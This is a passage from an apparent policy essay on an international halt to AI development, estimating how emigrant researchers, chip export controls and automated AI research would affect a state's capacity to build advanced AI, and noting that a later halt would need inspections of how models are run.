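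If only China stayed out, it would have plenty of trained people but poorer hardware. The coalition could cut off imported chips and the foreign tools that China still uses to make its own. According to the 2026 Reuters report, Chinese customers made up about 16% of the Dutch toolmaker ASML's sales in the first half of that year. The emigrants who mattered most might be chip engineers, since a specialist in EUV optics could help remove a hardware bottleneck that hundreds of extra AI researchers could not.

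### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research, which may soon stop being true. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research and development range from 2028 to 2033. The experts made these forecasts in 2025 and may have since changed their minds.

Partial automation would make each emigrant more important. If AI could do 80% of the work almost instantly, a person would have only the other 20% to do and could finish five times as much. If AI could do 96%, she could finish 25 times as much, and a team of 200 could do the work of 5,000. That would move the team from the 4% row of the table above to the top row and cut the wait to two and a half years.

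This assumes that the work left over is no harder than the rest and that the team has enough chips for its experiments. The last few per cent would probably include deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is wrong, and senior researchers are most likely to be good at both.

Once AI could do all the work, the number of chips would determine the size of the project's workforce. A model like Kimi K2 needs about 64 billion operations to produce one token, two for each active parameter. In theory, 16 H100s could produce 100,000 tokens a second. If the real figure were a tenth of that and each AI researcher used 50 tokens a second, those chips could run 200 AI researchers, as many as there are authors on the Kimi K2 paper. On the same assumptions, 35,000 chips could run more than 400,000 AI researchers.

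Kimi K2 is not good enough to replace the researchers who built it, and a model that could replace them might need far more compute per token. Copies of that model working as researchers would also have to share chips with their own experiments. But a state that obtained such a model could build a research team by copying it, without recruiting anyone from abroad.

The MIRI draft is meant to halt development before such models exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a later halt would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would mean more intrusive inspections.
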